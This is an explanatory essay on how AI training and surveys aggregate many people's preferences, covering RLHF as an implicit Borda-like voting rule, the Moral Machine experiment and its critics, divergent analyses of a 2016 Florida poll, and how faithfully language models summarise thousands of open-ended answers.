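AI developers combine many people's preferences too, usually without choosing a rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model and pick the better one. The developers use these choices to build a reward model, a program that gives each answer a score r. It assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer a to answer b is:

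1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

The developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls the formula this training optimises a "hidden ballot box".

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that, with unlimited data and evenly chosen pairs, a reward model's scores rank answers in the same order as a voting rule called the Borda count. Fitting the model adjusts each answer's score until its predicted average win rate matches its actual one. Because a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the answers end up ranked by how often they beat the others.

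Suppose the 100 people in the first example compare pairs of answers, each favouring a different one of the three values. Health wins 55% of its comparisons with jobs and 80% of those with freedom, an average of 67.5%. Jobs average 62.5% and freedom 20%. These averages equal the earlier Borda points divided by 200.

Training can then turn a modest difference in scores into a huge difference in how often the model gives each kind of answer. In an idealised version, an answer's share after training is proportional to its share before training multiplied by e^(t × r), where r is the answer's score and t is the strength of the training. In the example, the fitted score for health is 0.15 higher than for jobs and 1.46 higher than for freedom. If the three kinds of answer start out equally common and t is 1, 11% of the model's answers will favour freedom after training. If t is 10, fewer than one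 in a million will. Halpern and colleagues call this narrowing preference collapse.

Some developers discard disagreement before training by taking a majority vote on each pair of answers and keeping only the winner, so a 55–45 split counts the same as unanimity. Answers then rank by how many of these votes they win. Real reward models can also break a basic rule of fairness by ranking answer a below answer b even when everyone prefers a. This can happen because one set of parameters has to score every answer. Ge and colleagues proved it for a simple type of reward model, and later work extended the result to more complex ones.

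These are also the preferences of the people who made the comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if those people are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the trained model reflects a hidden aggregation rule, not society's preferences.

### What comparisons can't reveal

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for students from low-income families. RLHF would therefore train the chatbot to mention the grants less. Suppose 80% of students lose 1 point of satisfaction from seeing the information and 20% gain 10. Showing it raises average satisfaction by 1.2 points, but four out of five comparisons favor leaving it out.

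The comparisons show how many people prefer each answer, but not how much they care. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover people's average preference from such data, however much of it there is. They also caution that giving more weight to strong preferences isn't always good, since those with the most extreme preferences may want something dangerous.

They propose that the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. In a test, they trained it on two sets of comparisons, one in which people picked the more helpful answer and one in which they picked the less harmful one. The answers themselves could explain 89% and 77% of the variation in the separate sets, but 53% when the sets were combined. Developers can therefore use such a model to detect that people disagree, but they still have to decide what to do about it.

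Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much average satisfaction a training method can lose. They call this its distortion:

distortion = best possible average satisfaction ÷ average satisfaction the method achieves

They take the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and 5 means that average satisfaction could have been five times as high. They assume that satisfaction runs from 0 to 1 and that people choose somewhat randomly. The higher the number β, the more closely people's choices follow their preferences. When β is 10, someone who would be 0.1 more satisfied with one of two answers picks it 73% of the time.

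If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(β ÷ 2) × (1 + e^−β) ÷ (1 − e^−β)

This limit is about 1.08 when β is 1 and about 5 when β is 10. Nash learning from human feedback achieves it by looking for a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a vote. RLHF's distortion is at least about twice as high when β is large. When developers also require the trained model to stay close to the original, as they normally do, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, or even have no limit for some ways of choosing the pairs that people compare. Nash learning keeps its guarantee under these conditions. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut that skips the separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF.

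Nash learning also handles circular preferences better. In the earlier case with three equal groups, it would favour each value in a third of its answers. Such circles may be common. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof by Liu and colleagues that, under general assumptions about preferences, a circle becomes almost certain as the number of people grows.

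But distortion measures how well a method serves people on average, so a method with a perfect score can still leave a minority with nothing. In the example with 100 people, health beats each of the other two values in a vote. Without a requirement to stay close to the original model, Nash learning would therefore favour health in every answer, and the 20 people who put freedom first would do no better than under RLHF.

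### Guarantees for each group

Developers might prefer a rule that favours answers everyone finds acceptable. They could multiply people's satisfaction scores instead of adding them, much as Polis does with groups. If one answer gives everybody 2 points and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1, the averages are the same, but the first answer has the higher product.

Halpern and colleagues explain that if each person makes only one comparison, a crowd that doesn't care looks the same as one split into two equal camps with strong opposing views, because the choices divide evenly in both cases. Under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell these cases apart. A developer who collects only one comparison per person therefore can't use some of the fairer ways to combine people's preferences, even if the crowd is very large.

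Another approach is to give different people different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a method that achieves Gölz and colleagues' limit for many groups at once, even when the groups overlap. It compares each group's satisfaction with what the group would have had under the single mixture of answers that suits it best.

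The method was tested on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, which were used to simulate one comparison per person. Distortion (lower is better) was then measured for six overlapping groups, such as people with children and people who work from home. For the worst-served group, average distortion was 1.08 with the new method, 1.28 with Nash learning, and 1.12 when a coffee was chosen at random. Training on everyone's preferences together raised average satisfaction but lowered it for several groups, so the worst-served group would have been better off with no training.

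The test shows that the usual loss can be much smaller than the worst case. It assumed that people's choices follow their preferences exactly, a case where the theory sets no upper limit on distortion. However, preferences about coffee are very different from moral values, and Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups partly by looking at a tenth of the data.

The method can't produce a single list of priorities for a government, because its guarantees depend on treating people differently. The guarantees are also weaker for small groups. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, the allowance for sampling error is about ten times as large as for the whole population. Developers have to name the groups in advance, and the system must know which ones each user belongs to. People who have good reason not to tell a company their religion or ethnicity would not benefit from a guarantee for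 their group.

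## Which choices by the designers change the result?

The designers of a profile choose more than the aggregation rule, and their other choices can change the result just as much. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, sorts the choices into three decisions: whose values count (standing), how to find out what those people value (measurement), and how to combine the answers (aggregation). Baum writes about AI systems designed to act on society's views, but surveys and elections require the same decisions.

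The choice of whose values count, known as standing, can determine the result before anyone's values are measured. For example, a driverless car might learn how fast to drive from its passengers, who gain from speed while everyone else shares the pollution. A study that Baum cites found that programming alone can change such a car's energy efficiency by 13%. Elections also routinely exclude children, although about a quarter of the world's people are under 15.

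The method of measurement can change the result even when the same people answer. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people value the future compared with the present. The discount rates ranged from −6%, which makes a future benefit worth more than a present one, to infinity, which makes it worth nothing. Some studies asked about money and others about health, but Baum attributes much of the range to the methods. Different sources can also conflict about the same person. An environmentalist who drives fast will appear to have different values in a questionnaire than in driving records, and a designer has to decide which to use.

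Designers sometimes choose an aggregation rule without noticing. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the Twitter users who wrote to it, so the people who wrote most had the most influence, and they taught it to post obscenities. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* observes that methods for aligning AI often combine people's views implicitly or indirectly.

### Can designers leave these decisions to others?

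Some researchers have hoped to avoid the three decisions by building an AI system that works out society's values for itself. According to Baum, the main motives are that some designers think it unfair to impose their own ethics on everybody else, and some would rather not think about ethics. Baum argues that the plan fails in both cases because society has no single set of values for a system to find. Society's views can't settle the three decisions until someone has chosen whom to ask, how to ask them and what to do with the replies. The choice of whom to ask falls first to people who already have a say, as when men in the United States and elsewhere voted to give women the vote.

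A third defence is that large crowds make better moral judgements than individuals do. Baum replies that "better" needs a standard, and that using the crowd's own view as the standard would be circular.

Other researchers propose measuring what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The best-known version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", a plan for a very powerful AI. Baum answers that someone must still decide whether people should reflect alone or in groups, and when they should stop. Long reflection can also lead to strange conclusions, such as the philosopher David Benatar's view that people should stop having children.

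Baum accepts that the aggregation rule doesn't matter where everyone agrees, and that consulting people at least reduces how much designers impose their own views. He considers this only weak support for the approach. That seems too harsh, because a designer who picks one of several defensible ways to question a million people controls the outcome much less than one who writes the answer alone. But Baum's argument does refute any claim that a profile is neutral because it came from the public. How much the designers' choices matter in practice varies by case, and researchers have studied one case unusually closely.

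### The Moral Machine

The Moral Machine was a website, launched in June 2016, where visitors decided whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

Visitors saw 13 dilemmas in a session and could play as many sessions as they liked. In each dilemma, the car could stay on course or swerve, and one of two groups would die. Each group had one to five members, drawn from 20 types of character, including a girl, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. Twelve of the dilemmas focused on six features, with two dilemmas for each: sex, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of lives. The software also varied at random which group would die if the car did nothing, whether its members were passengers or pedestrians,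 and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The thirteenth dilemma was entirely random.

To estimate how much each feature mattered, the researchers compared how often the two kinds of character survived. For age, the calculation is:

effect = share of dilemmas in which the younger group survives − share in which the older group survives

The result was 0.49, the difference between the two groups' survival rates. One group always dies, so the younger group survived about 74.5% of the time and the older group 25.5%. The other features varied at random, so they roughly balance out. The strongest preferences were for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also tended, less strongly, to spare women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people.

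An average like this can hide what most people want. The effect would be 0.49 if every visitor spared the younger group about three times in four. It would also be 0.49 if 49% of visitors always spared the younger group and the other 51% ignored age, and so spared each group half the time. In the second case, most visitors would want the car to treat young and old alike.

### Who played, and does it matter?

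Among visitors who gave personal details, only 27% were women, and most had been to college and were in their 20s or 30s. Awad and colleagues checked whether this affected the results. When they weighted the American visitors to match census data on sex, age, income and education, only one of the nine effects changed direction or rank: the preference between pedestrians and passengers, which was the second smallest. They also split the visitors into two groups by age, sex, education, income, politics and religion in turn, and the two groups' preferences always had the same direction. The direction and order of the effects also stayed the same when they used only each visitor's first full session, so that keen players did not count for more.

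These checks make it fairly likely that the strongest preferences would also appear in a better sample of Americans, but they are weaker evidence for everyone else. Weighting by four traits assumes that a retired woman who plays an online game about car crashes thinks like one who doesn't, and splitting the visitors into halves can't reveal a small group with the opposite preferences. Awad and colleagues also report that countries culturally further from the United States, by a measure based on the World Values Survey, gave answers less similar to those of Americans (a correlation of 0.49). But that pattern could appear even if the visitors from every country were biased in the same direction.

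Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive. They add that the sample arguably resembles the internet-connected people who are likely to use driverless cars first. Giving the sample weight for that reason is a choice about whose values should count, and it is not an obvious one, since the cars could also kill pedestrians who have never been online.

### Three clusters of countries

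For comparisons between countries, the researchers kept the 130 that had at least 100 respondents. They described each country by its nine effects, put these on a common scale, and used a procedure that starts with every country on its own and keeps merging the most similar groups. They reported three clusters:

- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster contains countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its preference for sparing the young and people of high status is much weaker.
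- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, along with France and some territories with French ties. It has a stronger preference for sparing women, the young and the fit, and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets.

The clusters broadly match an existing cultural map of the world. They reappeared when the researchers used only visitors who had not opened the written descriptions, so language probably didn't cause them. But the number of clusters, three, depends on where the designers stop merging. Stopping sooner would have left smaller groups, such as the Scandinavian countries, separate. The common scale also lets the tiny preference for pedestrians influence the clusters as much as the huge preference for humans over pets. Each country enters as one set of averages, whether it had 101 respondents or 448,125, so a minority within a country can't form its own cluster, however distinct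 its values are.

### From a game to a voting rule

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18.3 million of the Moral Machine decisions, from 1.3 million visitors, to build a program that chooses for the car. They meant it only for dilemmas that the car has no technical way to avoid and that no law settles.

The first of their four steps is to collect the choices. The second is to build a model of each voter, which scores an outcome by adding up weights for 23 features, such as the number of girls or elderly men. If x and z are the features of two outcomes and β is the voter's list of weights, the chance that the voter prefers x is:

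Φ(β · (x − z))

Here Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 0.7 gives 76%. The third step averages all the voters' weights into one list. The fourth step, which runs in the car, uses those averaged weights to score the outcomes and picks the highest.

Suppose a car must spare either three adults or one child, and it picks the option that scores higher under the average of 100 voters' models. Each model gives 0.5 points per person spared, plus a bonus for a child. For 80 voters the bonus is 0.3, so the adults score 1.5, the child scores 0.8, and these voters choose the adults 76% of the time. For the other 20 the bonus is 1.7, and they choose the child 76% of the time. The average bonus is 0.58, which gives the child 1.08 points, so the car always spares the adults. But if the 20 chose the child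 so consistently that their models had a bonus of 4, and the 80 stayed the same, the average bonus would be 1.04, the child would score 1.54, and the car would always spare the child.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved a theorem that seems to answer Baum on aggregation. With a model of this kind, plurality, the Borda count and many other common rules all accept the outcome with the highest average score, so designers don't have to choose between them. However, this holds only after the third step has turned 1.3 million voters into one average voter. The designers had already made a decision about aggregation when they chose to average the weights.

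In tests on 3,000 dilemmas, the program agreed with a Borda count of the individual models 98.2% of the time with two outcomes to choose from, and 95.1% with ten, so reversals like the one in the example must be rare. But these figures don't measure agreement with people, since nobody knows what the 1.3 million visitors would have chosen together in a new dilemma.

The individual models may be poor because visitors made about 14 choices each, fewer than the 23 weights in each model. Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise to cancel out across so many people. In a simulation with simpler dilemmas, models based on 30 choices per voter led to the right winner 84.3% of the time, and 100 choices raised this to 92.4%. They also describe a related project in which a few dozen donors, volunteers, staff and recipient organisations helped a food charity in Pittsburgh decide where donations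 should go. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted their choices about 90% of the time.

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to the change of purpose, because Awad had said the original experiment was purely descriptive. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the change and concede that letting sex or profession affect who lives is contentious. Averaging can't fix that problem, because it removes errors that differ from person to person but not an error that the question causes in everyone.

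### An option to treat people equally

The Moral Machine gave visitors no way to say that a car should ignore someone's sex or age. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested the effect of adding that option. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how driverless cars should choose between, for example, men and women. One randomly selected group had to choose which to save, while the other could also choose to "treat the lives" of both equally.

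Of the people forced to choose, 87.7% saved women, but when others were given the third option of equal treatment, 97.9% chose it for men and women. About 80% chose it for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer, which was one of eight. The forced choices closely matched the Moral Machine's worldwide results, so the change was probably due to the extra option rather than a difference between the groups of people.

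Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the Moral Machine that made visitors choose between Black and white people. The totals might show a racial bias, but this would not mean that the public wants racist cars. Forced choices can lead a study to publish a prejudice against a marginalised group as a preference, even though the people who took part would disown it.

In a reply to Bigman and Gray, the Moral Machine researchers argued that their visitors could have ignored age by deciding on other grounds, and that if millions had done so, the effect of age would have vanished. But as the earlier example shows, a large effect could remain even if most visitors did this. Their second objection is stronger. The third option was more attractive because, unlike the first two, it didn't mention killing. An equally accurate wording would be that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly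 people".

Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this. In a second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law. According to the reply, support for equal treatment fell by 16 percentage points or more for half the questions. In a third study, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considered only things like the number of lives to one that also considered age, sex and status.

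The Moral Machine researchers also had unpublished data from sliders that visitors could set after a session. There was one slider for each feature, and the midpoint meant treating both sides equally. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, equality was the most common answer for sex, fitness and social status, but not for age, where most favoured the young. Status was the only feature on which the sliders clearly contradicted the earlier choices. The sliders may also have influenced people's answers, since each started at an estimate of the visitor's own preference.

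The two teams therefore agree more than their exchange suggests. With either method, people who can choose equality mostly want cars to ignore sex, fitness and status, and to save more lives. The methods give different results on age, so it isn't safe to report that the public strongly prefers either saving the young or treating all ages equally. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already ruled out distinctions by age in 2017.

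People can also answer differently when asked what they would buy than when asked what is right. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* describes earlier studies in which some of the same researchers questioned nearly 2,000 people. Participants thought that a car should give equal priority to passengers and pedestrians, but they would rather buy one that put passengers first.

### Five readings of one poll

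Designers' choices also change results in ordinary polling, even after the answers are in. In September 2016, the New York Times Upshot and Siena College (2016) polled 867 likely voters in Florida about the presidential election. Nate Cohn of the *New York Times* gave the raw data to four other teams and asked each to estimate the gap between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. Gelman (2016), in *Trump +1 in Florida*, lists the results:

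| Analysts | Estimated lead |
|---|---|
| Omero, Green and Rosenblatt | Clinton by 4 points |
| Franklin | Clinton by 3 points |
| Ruffini | Clinton by 1 point |
| New York Times and Siena College | Clinton by 1 point |
| Corbett-Davies, Rothschild and Gelman | Trump by 1 point |

The estimates differ by up to 5 points, although every team used the same survey responses. Gelman says his team's estimate differed mainly because it adjusted for party registration. The sample had a higher share of registered Democrats than the team expected among Florida's voters, so the team gave their answers less weight. Each team also made its own judgements about who was likely to vote, and HuffPost attributes the spread to those judgements. AAPOR's *2016 Election Polling Report* (2023) found that such judgements generally had small and inconsistent effects in 2016.

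Gelman thinks the spread is less dramatic than it looks. A 5-point range in the lead corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points in the lead, or about 1 point in each candidate's share. The poll's margin of error was 3.3 points for a single share, or roughly 6.6 points for the lead, so chance in selecting people could have changed the result more than the analysts' choices did. But pollsters publish the margin of error, and readers normally can't see the variation between analysts because they see only one team's analysis.

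Trump went on to win Florida narrowly. Voters had nearly two months to change their minds, so his win doesn't prove that Gelman's team had the best method, but an election at least provides a result to compare the estimates with. If five teams instead disagreed by 5 points about how many people put tradition above equality, nobody could find out later which was closest.

### Wording, menus and categories

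The effect of wording and answer order varies a great deal. AAPOR puts the advantage of being listed first on a presidential ballot at about a third of a percentage point, whereas answer order had an average effect of 7 points in Mercer's opt-in poll, and offering an alternative statement made a 19-point difference in Pew's question on military strength. Most voters have already made up their minds about a president, while many survey respondents have never thought about the question they are asked. People have settled views on some questions about values but not on others, and the Moral Machine researchers allow that preferences about driverless cars may not yet have settled. Language models that answer surveys are also sensitive to wording.

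A profile can cover only the options its designers offer, such as the 16 issues in the MY World vote. The Moral Machine's characters had categories for body size and social status but none for race, religion or disability. Its designers could therefore report that participants favored dogs over criminals, which one transport researcher quoted by Scientific American called unethical, but they could not report how participants would treat a wheelchair user.

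How designers group respondents matters just as much. The published tables for the Florida poll give separate results only for white, Black and Hispanic voters, so Asian and Native American voters appear only in the totals. "Hispanic" also combines Cuban Americans with Puerto Ricans, although Cuban Americans lean more Republican. Suppose a poll reached 60 Cuban Americans, 40% of whom supported a candidate, and 40 Puerto Ricans, 70% of whom did. The published figure for Hispanic voters would be 52%, which is 12 points too high for the Cuban Americans and 18 points too low for the Puerto Ricans. Baum compares the problem to gerrymandering, in which politicians redraw districts to win more seats with the same votes.

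### What a published profile should disclose

On standing, readers need to know the target population, who could not take part, and how many members of each group answered before weighting. Awad and colleagues reported the sex, age, income and education of visitors who supplied them, so critics know how few were women. Readers also need to know who commissioned the profile and how participants were recruited. GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* warns that once an AI system follows society's values, people have a reason to manipulate what the system finds, even by changing who belongs to the society.

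The profile should include the exact questions in every language, with all the answer options and their order. It should also show whether respondents could reject a choice or treat both sides equally, and how many skipped each question. It should list any small groups that the publisher merged into "other".

To judge how answers were aggregated, readers need the weights, the rule for combining answers, and a margin of error that accounts for the weighting. Shirani-Mehr et al. (2018) estimate that weighting should increase the standard errors of some leading polls by 30%, which would raise a margin of error of 3.3 points to 4.3. It is most useful to also report the result under at least one other reasonable choice, such as a different rule or set of weights. If the Florida poll had been published with all five estimates, readers would have seen that the data could not show who was ahead.

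The timing of the designers' choices also matters, because people who have seen the results can pick the method that gives the answer they like. Bigman and Gray registered their rule for excluding inattentive respondents in advance, and it removed 647 people from their main study. Awad and colleagues decided only after collecting their data to drop answers that took more than 30 minutes. They disclosed this and reported that other cut-offs made little difference. The rule removed only 33,838 of 39.6 million decisions. They also published the data and code, so anyone who doubts a choice can try another. Data from a survey of a small group can't always be published, because a few details may be enough to identify its members, but publishers can let independent researchers repeat the analysis under a confidentiality agreement.

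## How faithfully do language models summarise thousands of answers?

People who answer in their own words can raise matters that no questionnaire listed, but somebody then has to turn thousands of answers into a profile short enough to read. In published tests, language models sort answers into themes about as consistently as human analysts do. They do less well with unusual views, and the scores that governments publish would barely change if a model missed a rare view.

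### From answers to a summary

Suppose a city asks residents about its buses and gets 10,000 written answers. In 100 of them, people write that the ramps on the new buses are too steep for their wheelchairs. That complaint can be lost at any step between the answers and the summary.

The software first has to read the answers. For *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million public comments on proposed American regulations, but only about 71% were usable after processing. Some records were inaccessible, and the software couldn't read some of the PDF files. The usable share ranged from 43% at one agency to over 95% at several others. In the bus consultation, a handwritten letter would probably be more likely to be lost at this step than an answer typed into a web form.

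Software may also group near-identical answers so that a letter-writing campaign doesn't swamp the others. Spangher and colleagues grouped comments this way, then had a model extract claims (single points about a rule) only from representative comments in each group. If a wheelchair user signed a campaign's standard letter and added a sentence about ramps, this method could omit that sentence.

The next step is to sort the claims into themes. The 100 claims about ramps might form a separate theme, or they might be grouped with 900 complaints about the small print on timetables under "accessibility". In the second case, nine-tenths of the theme would be about timetables, and its description would probably be about timetables too.

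The model then labels every answer with the themes it mentions, and the software counts the labels. Small error rates distort the count for a rare theme much more than for a common one. If the model finds 80 of the 100 answers about ramps but also wrongly adds the label to 1% of the other 9,900, it reports 179 answers, 99 of which aren't about ramps, even though its accuracy on this theme is 98.8%.

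Finally, a model or an official picks quotations and writes the summary. Ten quotations drawn at random would have only about a 10% chance of including any mention of the ramps. Human analysts can lose a rare view at all the same stages, so a model's errors are hard to judge without comparing them with human errors.

### Interviews with 80,508 Claude users

In one of the largest studies of this kind, a single model did the interviewing, the labelling and the first selection of quotations. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview about AI during one week in December 2025. In all, 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages.

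Anthropic says that researchers set a study's goals, Claude drafts an interview guide, and the researchers revise it. In the interviews, Claude asked everyone the same main questions but adapted its follow-up questions to each person's answers. One main question was what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand, and another was whether AI could develop in ways that went against that vision or their values.

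Claude assigned each person one main wish and every concern they raised. The table lists all the wishes and nine of the most common concerns.

| Main wish (one each) | Share | Concern (any number) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% | Unreliable AI | 26.7% |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% | Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Life management | 13.5% | Loss of human autonomy | 21.9% |
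| Free time | 11.1% | Decline in people's thinking | 16.3% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% | Poor governance | 14.7% |
| Transforming society | 9.4% | Misinformation | 13.6% |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% | Surveillance and privacy | 13.1% |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% | Malicious use | 13.0% |
| Creative expression | 5.6% | Loss of meaning and creativity | 11.7% |

The nine wishes cover about 99% of people, and the other 1% expressed no wish. There is no "other" category, so every unusual wish was put into one of the nine. Counting only one wish per person also hides things that many people want but few want most. If every participant had named free time as their second wish, those answers would not have been counted.

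The follow-up questions affected the totals too. Many people began by talking about productivity, but when Claude asked what being productive would give them, they mentioned their families or rest. Anthropic reasonably treats the later answer as the underlying hope, but more people would probably have fallen under professional excellence in a questionnaire with no follow-up.

How answers are counted can affect the result as much as what people are asked. In a set of 80,508 interviews, a classifier that used people's answers to the question about concerns found that 26.7% were concerned about unreliability. A separate classifier searched each whole interview for complaints that unreliable AI gets in the way of good decisions, and found them in 37%.

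About 5% of interviewees, roughly 4,000 people, mentioned bias and discrimination, and 3%, roughly 2,400, mentioned harm to children and vulnerable groups. Anthropic's main list of 13 concerns omits both, and they appear only in a sentence about the "long tail". This study has enough interviews to describe such concerns in detail, which an ordinary survey of 1,000 people could not do.

### What the interviews can't show

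Anthropic acknowledges that the participants were active users who already found AI worth using, and that the interviews asked about hopes before concerns, so people may have put less effort into the later answers. *What do you want from AI?*, Hybrid Horizons' commentary on the study, provides some evidence of this, reporting that 97.6% of people gave a substantive answer about their wishes, compared with 88.1% about their concerns.

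Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), a later analysis of the same interviews, adds that only users of personal accounts took part. Claude also had to infer people's jobs from passing remarks, and could infer their career stage for only about half. The analysis could count only what people mentioned, so the 5% for bias and discrimination is the share who brought it up. Many more might have called it a concern if Claude had asked.

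Participation was very uneven across regions. North America and Western Europe supplied about 38,000 participants, or nearly half. Sub-Saharan Africa supplied about 2,000, or 2.5%, though it has around 15% of the world's people. The figure for Central Asia, rounded to the nearest thousand, is zero, so fewer than 500 people there took part. Anthropic still reports that 14% of them most wanted help with learning, which is at most 70 people.

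The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* notes that the AI interviewer was a product of the company running the study. People might be more polite about AI when an AI is interviewing them, or more candid because no human is listening. Many did criticise AI, and 10.8% complained that it is too agreeable. To measure the interviewer's effect, researchers would need to assign some people at random to a human interviewer.

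The day after publication, Anthropic corrected the sentence "Globally, 67% of people view AI positively" to say that 67% of *interviewees* expressed net positive sentiment. The original had attributed the opinions of one company's customers to people worldwide.

### Asking Americans who don't use AI

Anthropic (2026) also commissioned a survey, the Anthropic Public Record, that included people who don't use AI. In November and December 2025, YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over from its online panel. It set quotas within each state for age, gender, education and ethnicity, and weighted the results to match the population.

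Anthropic gives a national margin of error of 0.6 points, which corresponds to an effective sample size of about 27,000. But YouGov's panel is opt-in and excludes people without internet access, so the actual error may be larger. The survey is still a much better sample of Americans than a week's worth of Claude users.

The two studies' findings on jobs are hard to compare because they asked about worries differently. In the Public Record, 64% of Americans were worried about job losses from AI, while only 22.3% of the Claude users raised jobs and the economy. But the Public Record asked people about each of 20 possible harms, and people will agree to many more worries than they volunteer. Hopes are just as hard to compare. In the survey, 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI, chosen from a list of 17. In the interviews, medical hopes mostly fell under transforming society,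 the main wish of 9.4%, but the magic-wand question asked what AI would do for "you".

Comparisons within the Public Record are safer, because everyone answered the same questions. Among people who use AI at work every day, 54% were worried about job losses and 46% about becoming mentally dependent on AI. Among those who never use it at work, the figures were 70% and 62%. A sample of regular users would therefore make the public seem considerably less worried than it is.

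On other questions, interviewing only AI users would make little difference. About 6% of Americans used AI daily both at work and at home, and they were more likely to be young, male, urban and college-educated. They trusted AI companies more than other Americans did, but 74% of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71% of all Americans. Researchers who interview only AI users can't tell which of the users' opinions the rest of the public shares.

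### Asking people whether a summary reflects them

A summary can accurately reflect a poor sample or misrepresent a good one. To test summaries, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions and ratings, for *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* They recruited 300 Americans for each of ten questions, on subjects such as tipping, tariffs and refugees, and each person wrote an opinion. Five language models then wrote 750 summaries of these 3,000 opinions, some covering as few as ten.

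Another 4,500 people, six for each summary, wrote their own opinion on the question and then rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their perspective, how informative it was, how balanced it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

Testing 18 models would have required far more ratings than people could supply, so Zhu and colleagues trained a small model to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. On ratings it had not seen, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's actual ratings, compared with about 0.20 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model they tried as a judge. The trained model still accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in ratings (0.48² ≈ 0.23), so its averages over thousands of opinions are much more reliable than any single prediction.

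The 18 models got similar overall scores, from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Scores improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100 and then levelled off. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may handle long inputs better.

### How large is the gap for minority views?

For two of the questions, on tariffs and on how AI has changed people's lives, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions each. They asked the writers whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. Every model's summaries represented the people who said yes less well than they represented everyone else. The gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI.

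These gaps are larger than they look, because Zhu and colleagues compressed the five-point ratings when they converted them to a scale from 0 to 1. A rating of 1 became 0.25 and a rating of 5 became 0.75, to leave both ends free for answers from another task. A gap of 0.08 is therefore about 0.64 points on the original five-point scale, and 0.02 is about 0.16 points. The best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.07 in their overall scores, so on tariffs, holding a minority view could matter about as much as which model wrote the summary.

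They then extended the test to all ten questions, using software to pick out opinions unlike the rest. The average gap was 0.036, or 0.29 rating points, compared with 0.001 for randomly picked opinions. It was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model, so switching between these models would hardly help.

Part of the gap may come from the method. The judge learned from relatively few unusual opinions and may underrate how well a summary covers them. An opinion that differs from all the others will tend to differ from any summary of them, whoever writes it. The study compared models only with one another and doesn't show whether human writers would have done better. The people in the first test identified themselves by their opinions, so the result is evidence about minority views rather than marginalised groups.

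Not every gap is a fault, because a one-page summary can't give a view held by 3% of people as much detail as one held by 60%. But it could still include the less common view and how many people hold it.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether two models represented opinions near the start of a list of 500 or 1,000 better than those near the end, and found no consistent pattern. They also list sensitivity to the order of the opinions among the weaknesses of model summaries, but this result doesn't support that.

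### Merging opinions before the model writes

A model that reads a pile of conflicting answers has to decide what people think overall while it is also composing sentences. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, separated these two jobs and tested the result on film reviews. In their method, one model first records whether each critic was positive or negative about seven aspects of a film, such as its plot, performances and pacing. A formula then finds the overall description ω that is closest to all the critics' opinions, by making this total as small as possible:

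D(ω) = f(d(ω, K₁), …, d(ω, Kₙ))

Here Kᵢ is the set of opinions from critic i, d measures how far the description is from those opinions, and f is a rule for combining the distances. If several descriptions are equally close, the method averages them. It uses a language model only at the end, to turn the result into prose.

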